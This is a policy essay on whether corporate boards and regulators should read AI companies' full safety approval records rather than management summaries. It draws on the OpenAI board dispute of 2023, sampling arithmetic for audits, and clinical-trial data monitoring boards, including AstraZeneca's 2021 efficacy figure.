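# Giving Overseers Direct Access to AI Safety Approval Records

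## How an AI release is approved and what overseers see of it

Before an AI company releases a new model, someone at the company has to decide that the model is safe enough. The large developers have written procedures for this. Employees test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. An internal group then looks at the results, and an executive approves the launch or holds it back. The sign-off is the recorded decision, including any conditions.

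Overseers check these decisions. An overseer may be a board of directors, one of its committees, a trust with powers over the company, or a regulator. Overseers do not run the tests and seldom watch the deliberations. They mostly learn of a release from an executive summary, which is an account of the decision that management writes or commissions for them. The approval record is fuller and contains the sign-off, the evidence, the reviewers' opinions, any dissents, and the conditions the sign-off depends on. Overseers have direct access when they can read that record and question the people who wrote it, without management choosing what they see.

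The companies set out their procedures in documents usually called safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and all twelve frameworks included some commitment to internal or outside oversight. What overseers receive under them varies a good deal.

### From the first test to the launch

OpenAI's procedure is the easiest to follow through a single release because it applies to each deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the "Critical" threshold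 creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

When a new model is ready for testing, the review staff, the employees who judge whether models meet the company's rules, start with automated tests. They set a warning score for each test beforehand. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it, and they treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The questions about biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. Staff then compile the scores, and any observations that affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report.

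The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory work or attacks on the model by outside experts. It weighs the scores along with how sound the tests were and any other evidence it has, so two competent reviewers can disagree about the same scores.

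If the model has reached High, staff must also write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It covers how severe harm could occur, the protection against each route to harm, the evidence that the protections work, the remaining risk, and any notable limits of the information. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes other conditions.

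The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, accepts the remaining risk and decides whether the release goes ahead. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

The board comes last in the process. Its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release over safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). The committee also has "visibility into processes" and can require reports from OpenAI's leadership, and the full board can reverse a decision. But the committee gets its information from the people whose decision it is checking, and the framework does not provide for routine reports to it from the testers or the advisory group.

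Some of this may soon change. The framework's text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September, it rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Its safety news page listed no new framework between 7 October and 9 November (OpenAI, *Safety*). The position of the review staff is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

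Approval may also start earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If OpenAI makes this a rule, a model's first approval record will exist well before anyone proposes a launch.

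### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes its main safety document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released to the public and some that it uses only internally. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve the report and decide on any deployment plans that depend on it.

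After that, the two of them must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects some of the directors. The overseers therefore get more than a summary, including colleagues' criticisms of the analysis, but only after the decision is made. Anthropic needs their approval beforehand only when its case rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

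A launch between two Risk Reports has to meet fewer requirements. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, and Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis for a significantly more capable model. The duty to pass on internal feedback applies only to the Risk Report. For a launch between reports, the Trust might receive no more than one of the regular briefings that the policy guarantees it.

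Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives outsiders much less information. Once a model reaches one of the company's risk thresholds, it cannot be released externally until "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify that function, and its section on governance structure is three sentences long. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the update overall but objects that it does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

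| Company and version | Who reviews | Who decides | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Review staff write the reports; the Safety Advisory Group recommends | The CEO or a designated person | The board's safety committee, through leadership; employees can request a summary |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Internal experts draft the Risk Report; colleagues comment | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust receive the decision, the report and the feedback; at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report |
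| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Internal and external experts "as needed" | An unnamed "governance function" | No named body for single releases; unnamed corporate bodies review updates to the framework |

### What the record contains and what a summary leaves out

None of the three companies publishes a list of what belongs in an approval record. OpenAI's two reports come closest. Putting them together with the later steps of the procedure, a complete record of one release would hold:

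- the sign-off itself, with the name of the person who decided, the exact version of the model and the kind of release
- the test results, including tests that went badly and tests that staff repeated
- the safeguards, the evidence that they work, and an estimate of the remaining risk
- the advisory group's recommendation and its reasons
- the opinions of individual reviewers and outside experts, including those who disagreed
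- the conditions, such as a limit on use or a release to trusted customers first
- the date of each of these.

Even the full record can leave things out. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach the advisory group and the group's decision and reasoning. It does not commit to documenting when the chair overrules a member, or to keeping an internal record of why an executive departs from the group's advice. It does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, redacted or summarised where necessary.

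Companies rarely publish their board papers, so outsiders mostly have to infer what a summary leaves out until a dispute or an investigation brings a case to light. Someone shortening a file will probably keep the conclusion and cut whatever qualifies it. Dissent is likely to be cut early. Once the chair has settled the group's position, management can truthfully write that the group recommended release without mentioning that three members argued against it. Conditions can be lost too, so that "approved if the monitoring is working by March" becomes "approved". If the safeguards failed a first round of attacks and passed a second, a summary of the final state mentions only the pass, and the reader does not know to ask whether engineers fixed the weakness or only the cases that the testers happened to find.

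Dates may be the most useful item, because they let an overseer see whether staff tested the released version or an earlier one, and whether the advisory group gave its advice before or after the launch.

A company can make any of these omissions without acting in bad faith. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a self-review from October 2024. The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. An internal report had already noted the weak tests. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and published them itself. A one-line summary saying that the company had completed its evaluations would have been true, but readers would not have learned of either problem.

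### Documents, people and systems

An overseer can have access to documents, people, or the systems that log deployments. Each provides different information, and access to one does not include access to the others.

An overseer who has the documents can find any objection that somebody wrote down. Anthropic's rules give its board and Trust a version of this access. OpenAI's committee can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for and request it from leadership. Neither arrangement would show overseers a doubt that a tester raised in a meeting but never wrote down.

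The overseer has to ask the review staff what they would have added to the record, preferably without their managers present. How frankly they answer depends on the reporting line, meaning which superior receives their findings and controls their pay and job security. If the executive who approved the release also decides a tester's promotion, the tester has an obvious reason to soften criticism. To address this problem, Anthropic lets staff anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, whether or not they prove correct, and any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one director. However, the channel works only if an employee comes forward, and it covers only breaches of the policy, so a tester who thinks the company followed every rule and still misjudged the risk has nothing to report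 through it.

Overseers also need the systems that log which model went to which users, and when, to find releases that have no approval record. The frameworks allow such releases. OpenAI applies its procedure to deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, and the advisory group rules on doubtful cases. Google DeepMind can skip a fresh assessment when it judges that a new version has not changed substantially, or when the release is low-risk, such as one to a few trusted testers. Most of these exemptions are probably sensible, but an overseer who reads only approval records won't find a release that was wrongly exempted.

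The log should cover internal use too. Google DeepMind requires approval for high-risk internal deployments once a model passes certain thresholds, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release. Neither company's governance section, nor Anthropic's, gives overseers a right to read deployment logs. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic does plan to centralise the logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and misconduct. It also plans to publish the state of that work and any noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports, which at least one outside party would review. Overseers would learn what the company had found in the logs, but the plan gives them no right to read the logs themselves.

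### The case for summaries

Most directors are part-time and must also deal with accounts, lawsuits and hiring executives. OpenAI says one reason it relies more on automated tests is that it releases more often, and a director who tried to read every file at that pace would soon be exhausted.

Many directors would also struggle to interpret the records. A report that attackers got past a safeguard in some fraction of attempts may be alarming or routine, depending on how hard they tried and what they obtained. Someone who knows the tests can explain this in a paragraph, and a director who reads it may well understand the risk better than one who spends a weekend on the raw results. Direct access could also lead to false alarms, because reviewers often disagree in any healthy process, and a director who sees a disagreement without context can easily mistake it for a scandal.

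The argument about roles is probably the strongest. A board's job is to appoint executives, set limits and hold the executives to account, not to run the company. If directors re-examine every launch, they become part of the decision, and an executive whose model later causes harm can point out that the board read everything and raised no objection. Reviewers may also write less openly if they expect directors to read every remark.

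These are good reasons to give overseers a summary, but weaker reasons to give them only a summary. A director can read every summary and occasionally ask for the full record, or have someone competent read the full record on the board's behalf. Banks use internal audit for this, a department that checks the rest of the bank and reports to the board. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. The value of checking the full record occasionally can be partly calculated.

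### Two invented examples

The numbers in both examples are invented. They describe no actual company.

Suppose a company makes 200 releases, and 20 of them (10%) carry an unresolved objection. Management mentions half of these objections in its summaries. The overseer receives 10 summaries that mention an objection and 190 clean ones that don't, but 10 of the clean ones omit an objection. The chance of an unresolved objection behind a clean summary is therefore 10 in 190, or about 5%. If management never mentions objections, all 200 summaries are clean and the chance is still 10%, so the overseer learns nothing from reading one. In general, if a share *p* of releases carries an objection and management reports a share *r* of those, the chance of an objection behind a clean summary is *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

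The overseer knows neither *p* nor *r*. Ten flagged summaries out of 200 could come from the company above, which reports half its objections. They could equally come from a company that has 10 objections and reports them all, so that no clean summary hides one, or from a company that has 100 and reports one in ten, so that 90 of the 190 clean summaries (47%) hide one. The overseer can tell these cases apart by reading records, but not by reading more summaries. If the overseer reads the records behind five clean summaries picked at random, the chance of finding at least one hidden objection is about 96% at the company that reports one in ten and about 24% at the one that reports half. Five records are enough to expose gross concealment but too few to rule out milder concealment. The calculation also assumes that the objectors wrote their objections down.

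In the second example, a company has deployed 20 models, 2 of which have no sign-off. An overseer who checks 5 deployments at random misses both with probability (15/20) × (14/19), or about 55%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 45%. Checking 10 raises this to about 76%, and checking 15 raises it to about 95%. The overseer has to check 19 to be certain of finding one.

These figures hold only if the overseer samples from the list of deployments. An overseer who samples from the folder of sign-offs will find no problems, however many they check, because the two missing sign-offs are not in the folder. With 20 entries, there is little reason to sample. The overseer can compare the two lists in full, a check known as reconciliation, and find both gaps. This works only if management cannot secretly edit the deployment list. Otherwise, a launch that nobody approved could be missing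 from both lists.

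## OpenAI in 2022 and 2023: a board is told that features were approved

Before OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework, it shared a review committee, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), with Microsoft, its commercial partner and a major investor. In October 2023, OpenAI briefly described the DSB in a document for the UK AI Safety Summit (OpenAI, 2023). Either company needed the DSB's approval to deploy a model above a certain level of capability, but the DSB did not rule on whether to train a model. Its reviews emphasised adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also considered alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. GPT-4 was the first model that qualified for review. OpenAI did not state in the document where the threshold lay, who sat on the DSB or what records it kept.

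The overseer in this case is OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the DSB. The directors governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and they could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. They dismissed him in November 2023, saying he was "not consistently candid" with them, and reinstated him within days. Much of what outsiders know about the DSB came out in the dispute over his dismissal.

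The directors depended on what Altman, the chief executive, told them for news of the DSB's work, as for most other company matters. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports that Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who joined the board in 2021, later called him the directors' "main conduit to the company".

### Three enhancements to GPT-4

In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner reportedly asked for the documents and found that the DSB had approved only one. This account comes from a book about Altman by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which the newspaper excerpted in March 2025. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* and *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, summarise the episode.

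Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey based the excerpt on dozens of interviews with insiders. People speaking to a reporter are not under oath, and some of these insiders had taken sides. The one small test of her accuracy came in October 2025, when lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, about two passages in her article. He had not spoken to her for it. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a board on which most members were not obviously friendly with Altman. He denied expecting employees to cheer the dismissal, and said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Hagey therefore seems to have the events roughly right, though perhaps not every detail.

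Toner made a broader accusation under her own name in a 2024 podcast interview. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). By her account, he could always explain why a problem was minor or why somebody had misinterpreted it.

Altman's statement could also have an innocent explanation. Someone on his staff may have told him that all three enhancements had passed, or DSB members may have agreed to them in conversation but not yet signed anything. The signed approvals would show whether the DSB had approved all three. There should be one for each enhancement, with the model version, any conditions, the date and the names of the people who approved it. If only one exists, the DSB had approved only one. The approvals would not show whether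 Altman lied or made a mistake, so an investigator would also need the messages he had received before the meeting.

The claim was unusually easy to check because Altman had given a number and named a committee, so a director could look for three approvals. If he had said only that GPT-4 was going through safety review, Toner would have had nothing definite to look up. She also had to be suspicious enough to ask. If the DSB had sent its decisions straight to the directors, they could have corrected the error without anyone having to challenge the chief executive.

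### The test in India

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 on users in India before the DSB had approved it. The evidence for this is stronger because a former employee testified to it under oath in the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, filed the current lawsuit in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI, its co-founder Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk also owns a competing AI company, and OpenAI has argued that he is suing mainly to undermine a rival, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

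The witness was Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI's AGI readiness team in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) She testified on 7 May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent, because the company would need safety procedures that people reliably followed as the technology became more powerful.

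Hagey had reported the same test a year earlier. In her account, Altman did not tell the directors that Microsoft had gone ahead without approval, and one of them reportedly heard about it from an employee. Summaries of her account differ over how much Altman was to blame. thezvi writes that he "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* faults him only for failing to tell the board. If Altman agreed to the launch, he helped break a rule that OpenAI had made with Microsoft. If Microsoft acted alone and he found out afterwards, he was at fault only for not telling the board. Any emails between the two companies about the launch would show whether he agreed to it.

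This was harder for the directors to discover than the missing approvals. Altman had made no claim about India that Toner could check, so nothing prompted her to ask for documents. The directors needed a list of the places where GPT-4 was running, to compare with the DSB's approvals. Instead, they found out only because an employee who knew about the test was willing to mention it to a director.

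### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

The best evidence concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. In a video deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. As a precaution, she made sure that the DSB reviewed the model.

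Murati spoke under oath and took part in both of the conversations she described, but she was not present for the most important conversation, between Altman and Kwon. Kwon might have told Altman loosely that a review was probably unnecessary, then given Murati a stricter answer when she asked him. Murati also now runs a competing AI company. She was not simply a witness for Musk's side, though, because she had wanted Altman back in November 2023, and in the same deposition she criticised the directors for dismissing him without a process that people could trust, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

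A written legal opinion would have settled the matter if it gave Kwon's name, the date, the version of the model he had considered and the reason that version fell outside the DSB's rules. If Kwon never wrote one, a rule that exemptions count only in writing would have required GPT-4 Turbo to go to the DSB, where Murati sent it anyway. Directors could also use the opinion to judge whether an exemption was reasonable. thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, says that skipping the review in this case would not have been crazy.

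In autumn 2023, Sutskever told the independent directors about the episode in a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. One section covered what Altman had told Murati about Kwon's opinion and included screenshots from Murati. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. At the time of the memo, he had thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but his knowledge was second-hand. He recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing the people the memo named. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

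The directors had relied first on a second-hand account from Altman, whom they were supposed to oversee, and then on one from Sutskever, who wanted Altman dismissed. With direct access, they could have asked Kwon what he had said and asked the DSB for its file on the model.

The directors' reliance on Murati also made the dismissal harder to defend. According to thezvi's reading of Hagey, they kept quiet about their reasons largely to protect her. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that after the dismissal, Murati and other executives said the executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. A director who holds the DSB's own approvals can cite them without exposing an employee. The approvals would have given the directors evidence to show, but might not have saved them, since nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and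 many stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares.

### Replies from Altman and the new board

Altman's public answers have mostly concerned matters other than how many enhancements the DSB had approved. Peters reports that when The Verge asked him why the board had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for the directors. According to Hagey, he responded to a separate complaint, that he had not disclosed his personal ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, by saying that the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons, and that he did not benefit from it. At the trial in May 2026, according to Axios, he testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, while Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility.

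The most thorough defence of Altman came from an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. After his return, a special committee of the new board, made up of its chair Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, hired the firm to examine his dismissal. The lawyers reviewed 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) describes the summary of the findings that OpenAI published in March 2024. WilmerHale found that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Taylor said the new board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI.

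These findings and the three stories could all be true. Campbell did not consider the India test very dangerous, and a director could think GPT-4 safe and still object to being told falsely that a committee had approved its features. Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified in 2026 that the board could not trust the information it received enough to make informed decisions, according to TechCrunch. Her complaint was about candour, which a finding about the products' safety does not address.

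WilmerHale's lawyers may well have seen the DSB's approvals among the 30,000 documents. The public received only OpenAI's summary, which does not explain what caused the loss of trust. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened, and that this troubled her more than anything else about the affair. Her opinion carries limited weight because she is close to Musk and his lawyers represented her, but publishing the relevant approvals would have been a simple way to answer it.

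Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, rejecting the former directors' account. They pointed to the WilmerHale review and said Altman had been forthcoming with them. Their experience is relevant to how he treated the new board, but it began after the events in dispute.

The old board's critics have a stronger case on procedure. WilmerHale found that the directors had not given Altman a chance to respond to their concerns, and Sutskever himself called the process rushed. Direct access to the records would have helped Altman too. If the DSB had approved all three enhancements, he could have cleared himself by producing the two missing approvals.

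### Finding a launch that nobody approved

If the DSB had kept a perfect log, with every approval signed, dated and open to the directors, Toner could have checked the three enhancements in a few minutes. But she would have learned nothing from it about the test in India, because the log would have had no entry for that test whether Microsoft ran it without approval or never ran it at all. A director who thought there was a 5% chance of an unapproved launch before reading the log should still have thought so afterwards. Making the log tamper-evident, like the Certificate Transparency logs for website certificates, would not have helped, because nobody needed to alter anything to hide the test.

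The directors could have found it by comparing the list of deployments with the list of approvals. GPT-4 Turbo shows why they would also have needed a list of written exemptions, since some launches may properly skip review. Any launch that was neither approved nor exempt would need explaining.

Somebody has to supply *D*, and in this case OpenAI may not have been able to. Microsoft deployed the model through its own search engine. According to OpenAI's document for the UK summit, Microsoft was also the only outside company to which it distributed the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its most powerful models. Microsoft could therefore probably run GPT-4 on its own computers without leaving a trace in OpenAI's logs. OpenAI's directors would have needed a right to see Microsoft's release records, and only an agreement between the companies could give them that right.

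The comparison also has to be exact. The DSB did eventually review GPT-4, and OpenAI told the UK summit about that review without mentioning India. Someone who checked only the model's name would have found GPT-4 on both lists and seen no problem. The invented example below shows this mistake.

| Deployment | Start | Entry in the records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, partner's search engine, one country | Week 5 | None before week 18 | No approval |
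| Model X, general release | Week 20 | Approval, week 18 | Approved |
| Model X Fast, general release | Week 40 | Written exemption, week 39 | Exempt, if the reasons hold up |

The approval from week 18 appears to cover the launch in week 5 if only the names are compared. The dates show that the launch came first, and the version numbers would also reveal a mismatch if the partner had tested an earlier version of the model. The companies would also have to agree that a trial on members of the public counts as a deployment. Otherwise Microsoft could call the launch a test and leave it off the list.

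Reconciling the lists finds an unapproved launch only after users have the model, so directors who do it monthly could be a month late. It also doesn't test the quality of the reviews. According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner said in her deposition that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests that some of its early approvals gave little assurance of safety even when they were genuine.

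GPT-4 was the first model that qualified for the DSB's review, so the lists would have been short enough for one person to compare in an afternoon. The directors would have learned of the India test without waiting for an employee to mention it, and they could have asked Altman about it soon after it happened. Likewise, OpenAI's current Safety and Security Committee can delay a release only if it knows about it.

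## Clinical trials: monitoring boards that see the unblinded data

OpenAI's directors in 2023 knew less about the safety reviews than the chief executive they supervised. By contrast, many large drug trials are overseen by a data and safety monitoring board, a small group of outside experts who know more than the company does because they examine the results while the trial is still running. The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, normally has to wait until the end.

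Many of these trials are blinded, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know who was randomly assigned the new drug and who was assigned a placebo or the usual treatment. Someone still has to watch for harm, which a doctor often cannot recognise by looking at one patient. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the US drug regulator's main guidance on these boards, gives the example of a new diabetes drug. People with diabetes already have more heart attacks than other people, so a single heart attack cannot show whether the drug is harmful. Someone has to unblind the data, or sort the results by treatment, and count the heart attacks in each group.

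US government agencies began using monitoring boards in the early 1960s. In 1967 an advisory group to the National Institutes of Health proposed making them formal committees, because people closely involved in a trial might not judge its early results objectively. Drug companies adopted the boards mostly from the 1990s.

The 2006 guidance is still current. The FDA's draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is not in effect, according to the FDA, and the agency's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version up to 20 October 2026. Both documents are advisory, and US regulations require a board only for some emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. The draft strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness.

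### Members, charter and reports

The sponsor usually appoints the board, which may have as few as three members. Most are doctors in the relevant specialty, and at least one is a statistician. The FDA advises sponsors not to choose anyone with a serious financial interest in the result or known for strong views on the treatment. It also advises against doctors who are enrolling patients in the trial, because seeing the early trend might change how they recruit. The agency concedes that boards are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent", since the sponsor picks the members, sets their task and pays them.

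The board works under a written charter. According to the FDA's 2024 draft, the charter should be in place before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. It should set out:

- who sits on the board, who votes, and how the sponsor checks for conflicts of interest
- when the board meets, who may attend each part of a meeting, and how many members make a quorum
- which analyses the board will receive, and when
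- who prepares those analyses, and who else may see them.

The sponsor and the board must both agree to it. If they settled these points after seeing some results, a critic could suspect them of choosing the rules to favor the drug.

An independent statistician, who is not a member of the board, prepares a report in two parts. The open part, which the sponsor receives, pools all the patients and covers matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late data. The closed part compares outcomes and side effects between the groups, and only the board and the statistician see it.

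Meetings follow the same division. In the open session, the sponsor's staff can explain things the board might otherwise misread, such as a clinic's trouble collecting some measurement. They then leave, and the board discusses the closed report with the statistician. Afterwards the board may call the sponsor back to share its recommendation.

The board, which the FDA calls a data monitoring committee (DMC), can recommend that the trial continue, change, pause or stop. A change might mean lowering the dose, excluding patients at particular risk or warning the participants. The board may recommend stopping because the drug is doing harm, because it clearly works, or because the trial no longer has a realistic chance of showing that it works. It usually needs less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. Most reviews end with a message as short as "The DMC recommends that the study continue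 as designed." When the board recommends something else, it gives the sponsor its reasons but shares as few interim figures as possible.

The sponsor makes the final decision, so the board cannot stop a trial by itself. But a sponsor would find it hard to hide a warning. If the board reports an excess of serious side effects, the sponsor has to investigate whether it must notify the FDA. The board also keeps separate minutes of its closed sessions. After the trial, the FDA can ask for these minutes and the data behind each interim analysis to see what the board knew and when.

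### AstraZeneca's vaccine figure

On Monday 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic disease in its US trial, meaning that vaccinated participants fell ill at about a fifth of the rate of those given a placebo. The analysis covered 32,449 participants, of whom 141 had developed symptomatic Covid-19, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*.

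The monitoring board objected the same day and notified AstraZeneca and two US government bodies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority. Gale (2021) reported that NIAID made the objection public early on Tuesday. In its statement, which appears in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*, NIAID said AstraZeneca "may have included outdated information", which may have given an incomplete view of the vaccine's efficacy.

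The board's letter, which The New York Times obtained, was blunter. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reports that the board put efficacy at 69–74% based on the data then available, and describes the letter as accusing the company of deliberately misleading the public. NIAID did not repeat that accusation.

AstraZeneca answered within hours. It said the 79% came from a pre-planned interim analysis with a cut-off of 17 February, and that a preliminary look at the fuller results was consistent with that analysis, according to HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021). CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reports that the company also agreed to give the board its most recent data. On 25 March AstraZeneca announced a revised figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. The peer-reviewed paper, published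 that September, gave 74%.

The company's correction was small, from 79% to 76%, and the revised figure was still two points above the top of the board's range. Few people would accept a vaccine that was 79% effective but refuse one that was 76% effective, and NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, still thought it was probably a very good vaccine.

However, the added cases looked noticeably worse for the vaccine. The trial gave the vaccine to two participants for every one given a placebo. With that ratio, the efficacy percentages imply that about 42 of the first 141 cases were in the vaccine group, and about 62 of the 190. About 20 of the 49 added cases were therefore in vaccinated people, which implies an efficacy of around 65% for those cases alone. That estimate is very uncertain with so few cases, but it suggests why the board minded a summary that left out the previous 33 days.

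The board could find the problem because it already held the later data, and it objected within a day. It did not have to become suspicious and ask for documents, as Helen Toner did at OpenAI. A journalist or shareholder could not have found the problem by reading the announcement closely, because the announcement described a real analysis and reported the result correctly.

The board could also tell someone other than the company. If it had written only to AstraZeneca, the public would have depended on AstraZeneca to correct its own figure. The company might well have done so, since it was already preparing the fuller analysis, but probably without saying that its overseers had objected.

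### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Testing the results early raises the risk of a false positive. Researchers commonly test a drug at the 5% level, which means that if the drug does nothing, they have a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. That figure assumes that they test once. If a board tests five times and is ready to stop the trial at the first significant result, the chance is higher than 5%, because any of the five tests could produce a false positive.

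If the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But each look includes all the patients from the earlier looks, so the tests overlap and the true figure is about 14%. To see where it comes from, suppose the data arrive in five equal batches, and let *X*₁ to *X*₅ be the standardised difference between the groups in each batch. If the drug does nothing, these are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test statistic at look *k* is

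*Z*ₖ = (*X*₁ + … + *X*ₖ) / √*k*.

A single test at the 5% level raises an alarm when *Z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The chance that at least one of *Z*₁ to *Z*₅ goes outside those limits is 14.2%.

The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at the early looks and to fix the thresholds before the trial begins. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published the best-known scheme in 1979. With *K* planned looks, the threshold at look *k* is *c* × √(*K*/*k*), where the constant *c* keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. For five looks, *c* is about 2.04.

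| Look | Share of data | False-alarm rate so far if every look uses 1.96 | O'Brien-Fleming threshold for *Z* | Chance of passing that threshold at this look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.3% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 10.7% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 12.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 14.2% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

At the first look, the board would stop for benefit only on a result that chance alone would produce about five times in a million. The four earlier looks raise the threshold at the last look only slightly above the usual 1.96. An alternative scheme by Stuart Pocock uses the same threshold, about 2.41, at every look. This makes early stopping easier, but a drug with a moderate effect is more likely to fail the final test.

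The board does not have to follow the thresholds. The FDA expects members to use their judgement, for instance by continuing a trial that has crossed the boundary for benefit if a worrying side effect has appeared. Stopping for benefit before the trial crosses the boundary is more serious, because the 5% guarantee no longer holds and nobody can say exactly how strong the evidence is.

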